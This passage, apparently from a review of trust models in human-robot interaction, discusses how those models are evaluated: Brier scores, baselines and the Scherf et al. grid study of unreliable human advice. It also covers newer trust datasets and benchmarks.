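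A common way to check such numbers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction and the outcome, where a correct instruction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If both operators stay as accurate as before over their next 20 instructions, predictions of 0.82 and 0.34 would give a Brier score of about 0.36. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would give 0.25, so the robot would do better without the formula. The check requires a record of which instructions were correct, obtained independently of the formula.

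Dorbala and colleagues run into this problem when they reward a robot for matching its trust value to how confident people sound, and then present the match as a result. Rewards are a common measure for probabilistic models, but they are more informative than a trust score only if they depend on reaching the goal rather than on the score itself.

Researchers who model natural trust can check their models by asking people how much they trust the robot. In their medicine-delivery game, Mangalindan and colleagues had participants rate their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. They averaged the ratings and the program's estimates over groups of three trials, and report that the two correspond. But the questions vary between studies. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), another systematic review, found that 26.5% of its studies used custom questions and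 20.6% used validated instruments.

### What the models were compared with

Most of the 101 studies measure results such as completion times, collisions or correct actions, as well as the trust score. The vast majority of comparisons are between a system that uses trust and the same system without it. This is a fair test of whether the added program helps, but how much it proves depends on what the robot does without that program.

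At the junction, the operator was right 60% of the time and the robot 70%, with independent errors. A trust-based robot that chose correctly 68% of the time would beat one that always obeyed the operator, and researchers could truthfully report that trust had improved performance. But the trust-based robot would do worse than one that always ignored the operator. A convincing test needs both simple rules as baselines, along with a count of who has been right more often. At least one of the two parties is right 88% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), so no method of choosing between them could do better.

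Vinanzi and colleagues count only two studies that compare their results with other published frameworks. In one, Rishwaraj and Ponnambalam compared a method for robots that judge other robots with three earlier methods in the same setting. In the other, Xu and Dudek compared OPTIMo with earlier models. The true number is probably a little higher, since Ali and colleagues also used another group's method as a baseline. But there are still too few comparisons to rank the models in this field by accuracy.

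Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) wrote in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that most models belong to a single domain, so researchers can't compare them and have no scale for measuring their accuracy. Six years later, Vinanzi and colleagues still found no agreement on which measures to use.

### Tests in which either side can be right

A test of whether a model can decide whom to follow should include some disagreements where the human is right and some where the robot is right. The review's table lists each study's task and measures, but not how often the human and robot disagreed or which of them was right, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 101 studies meet this standard.

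Several experiments in earlier sections don't test when a robot should rely on a human. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot never failed, Pepper had no information of its own about the sticker when it chose where to look, and the operator in Kuzmenko and Shvai's benchmark has no private knowledge that would make a refusal wrong.

Two studies of robots that learn from human teachers come closer. In *Tirl*, which Rutard and colleagues published in 2020, a program learns a task from its own rewards and from teachers who may be inadequate. According to the review, they tested it in a maze with teachers of decreasing ability. Trust is highest when the teacher's estimate of each action's value matches the learner's. This could penalise a good teacher early on, when the learner's estimates are still poor.

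*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) contains the clearest test of disagreement between a robot and its adviser. A simulated robot crosses a grid of 20 squares, earning 100 points for reaching the goal and losing 100 for entering a fire and 1 for each ordinary step. For the first 20 attempts, a simulated adviser recommends a direction on every square. The advice is wrong on only one square, and the robot can reject the advice and follow what it has learned itself.

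The robot keeps a separate trust score for each square and piece of advice. The score is the lowest of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Consistency depends on how often the adviser has recommended the same direction there, in up to ten recent pieces of advice. It is (share − 0.5)/0.5, or 0 if the share is below a half.
- Hindsight compares the best total reward the robot has earned after that advice with the best totals for other advice.
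- Behaviour depends on how quickly the adviser responds and how much their face moves.

The robot also has a self-confidence value that rises with every attempt. It rejects advice with a probability equal to 1 minus trust or its self-confidence, whichever is higher. Suppose an adviser has said "right" on a square nine times out of ten, which gives a consistency of 0.8, and that hindsight is 0.9 and behaviour is 0.7. Trust is then 0.7, so with a self-confidence of 0.2, the robot rejects the advice 30% of the time.

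Scherf and colleagues compared this with an earlier published rule, in which self-confidence grows over time and is the same on every square. When the bad advice was a random wrong direction each time, consistency and hindsight together were enough for the robot to learn significantly faster than with the older rule or with no advice. When the adviser always gave the same wrong direction, the two together gave no discernible advantage, and the robot did better only after the researchers added behaviour.

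That last result depends on the simulation's assumption that the adviser looks unsure when wrong and sure when right, with a 5% chance of a misleading signal either way. An operator who confidently misremembers a building would look as sure as one who remembers it well. Scherf and colleagues also ran sorting tasks on a real robot with 28 people and examined how uncertainty about the task affects response times and facial movements.

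In this grid, the adviser knows more than the robot early on, but later the robot's experience is the better guide on the one bad square. The robot can enter the same square repeatedly until it learns which direction works, and it could eventually discover alone everything the adviser knows. A search robot may get only one attempt at each junction. It would then have no earlier advice about that junction to check for consistency and no earlier rewards to look back on.

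### Shared data since the review's cut-off

Much of the newer shared data concerns people's trust in machines. *An EEG Benchmark Data Set for Data-Driven Trust Assessment in Social HRI* (2025) presents brain activity recordings from 21 people for studying trust in social robots. *TRUCE-AV* contains trust and comfort ratings from 31 people during drives in a simulated autonomous car. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025) combines people's reported trust in a robot partner with data from a wristband, eye-tracking glasses and a camera, and the researchers plan to release the dataset. Shared data at least lets different groups test their programs on data from the same people.

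Two other recent works use more demanding tests. *Multi-Contextual Analysis for Trust in HRI* examines whether a program that predicts trust in a competitive game can adapt to a collaborative one. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) checks a simulation against correlations from a published meta-analysis. It uses 500 simulated observations for each factor, and its code is public. The check is lenient, however, because a result passes if it falls anywhere within the published plausible range. For people's general propensity to trust, the simulation passed with a correlation with trust of 0.15, while the published correlation is 0.22, with a range of 0.14 to 0.30.

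Despite its name, *RoboTrustBench* (2026) tests models that generate video of a robot carrying out an instruction. Its scenes come from a collection of 76,000 real robot recordings. Some instructions are impossible because they mention an object that isn't there. Others are possible but difficult, for example because something partly hides the object. A robot might fail to see the object in either case, but the person giving the instruction is wrong in the first and right in the second. Researchers could use such pairs to test how a robot handles disagreement with a person, by asking it whether to trust the instruction or its camera.

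A test with real operators would need a record of what each side chose and which choice was correct, as Shi and colleagues have for their written questions. Estimating how often the operator is right in a disagreement, to within 5 percentage points, takes about 370 disagreements. If the accuracies match those at the junction and errors are independent, getting that many disagreements would take about 800 decisions, or a manageable 29 each for a group of 28 people. The real number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.
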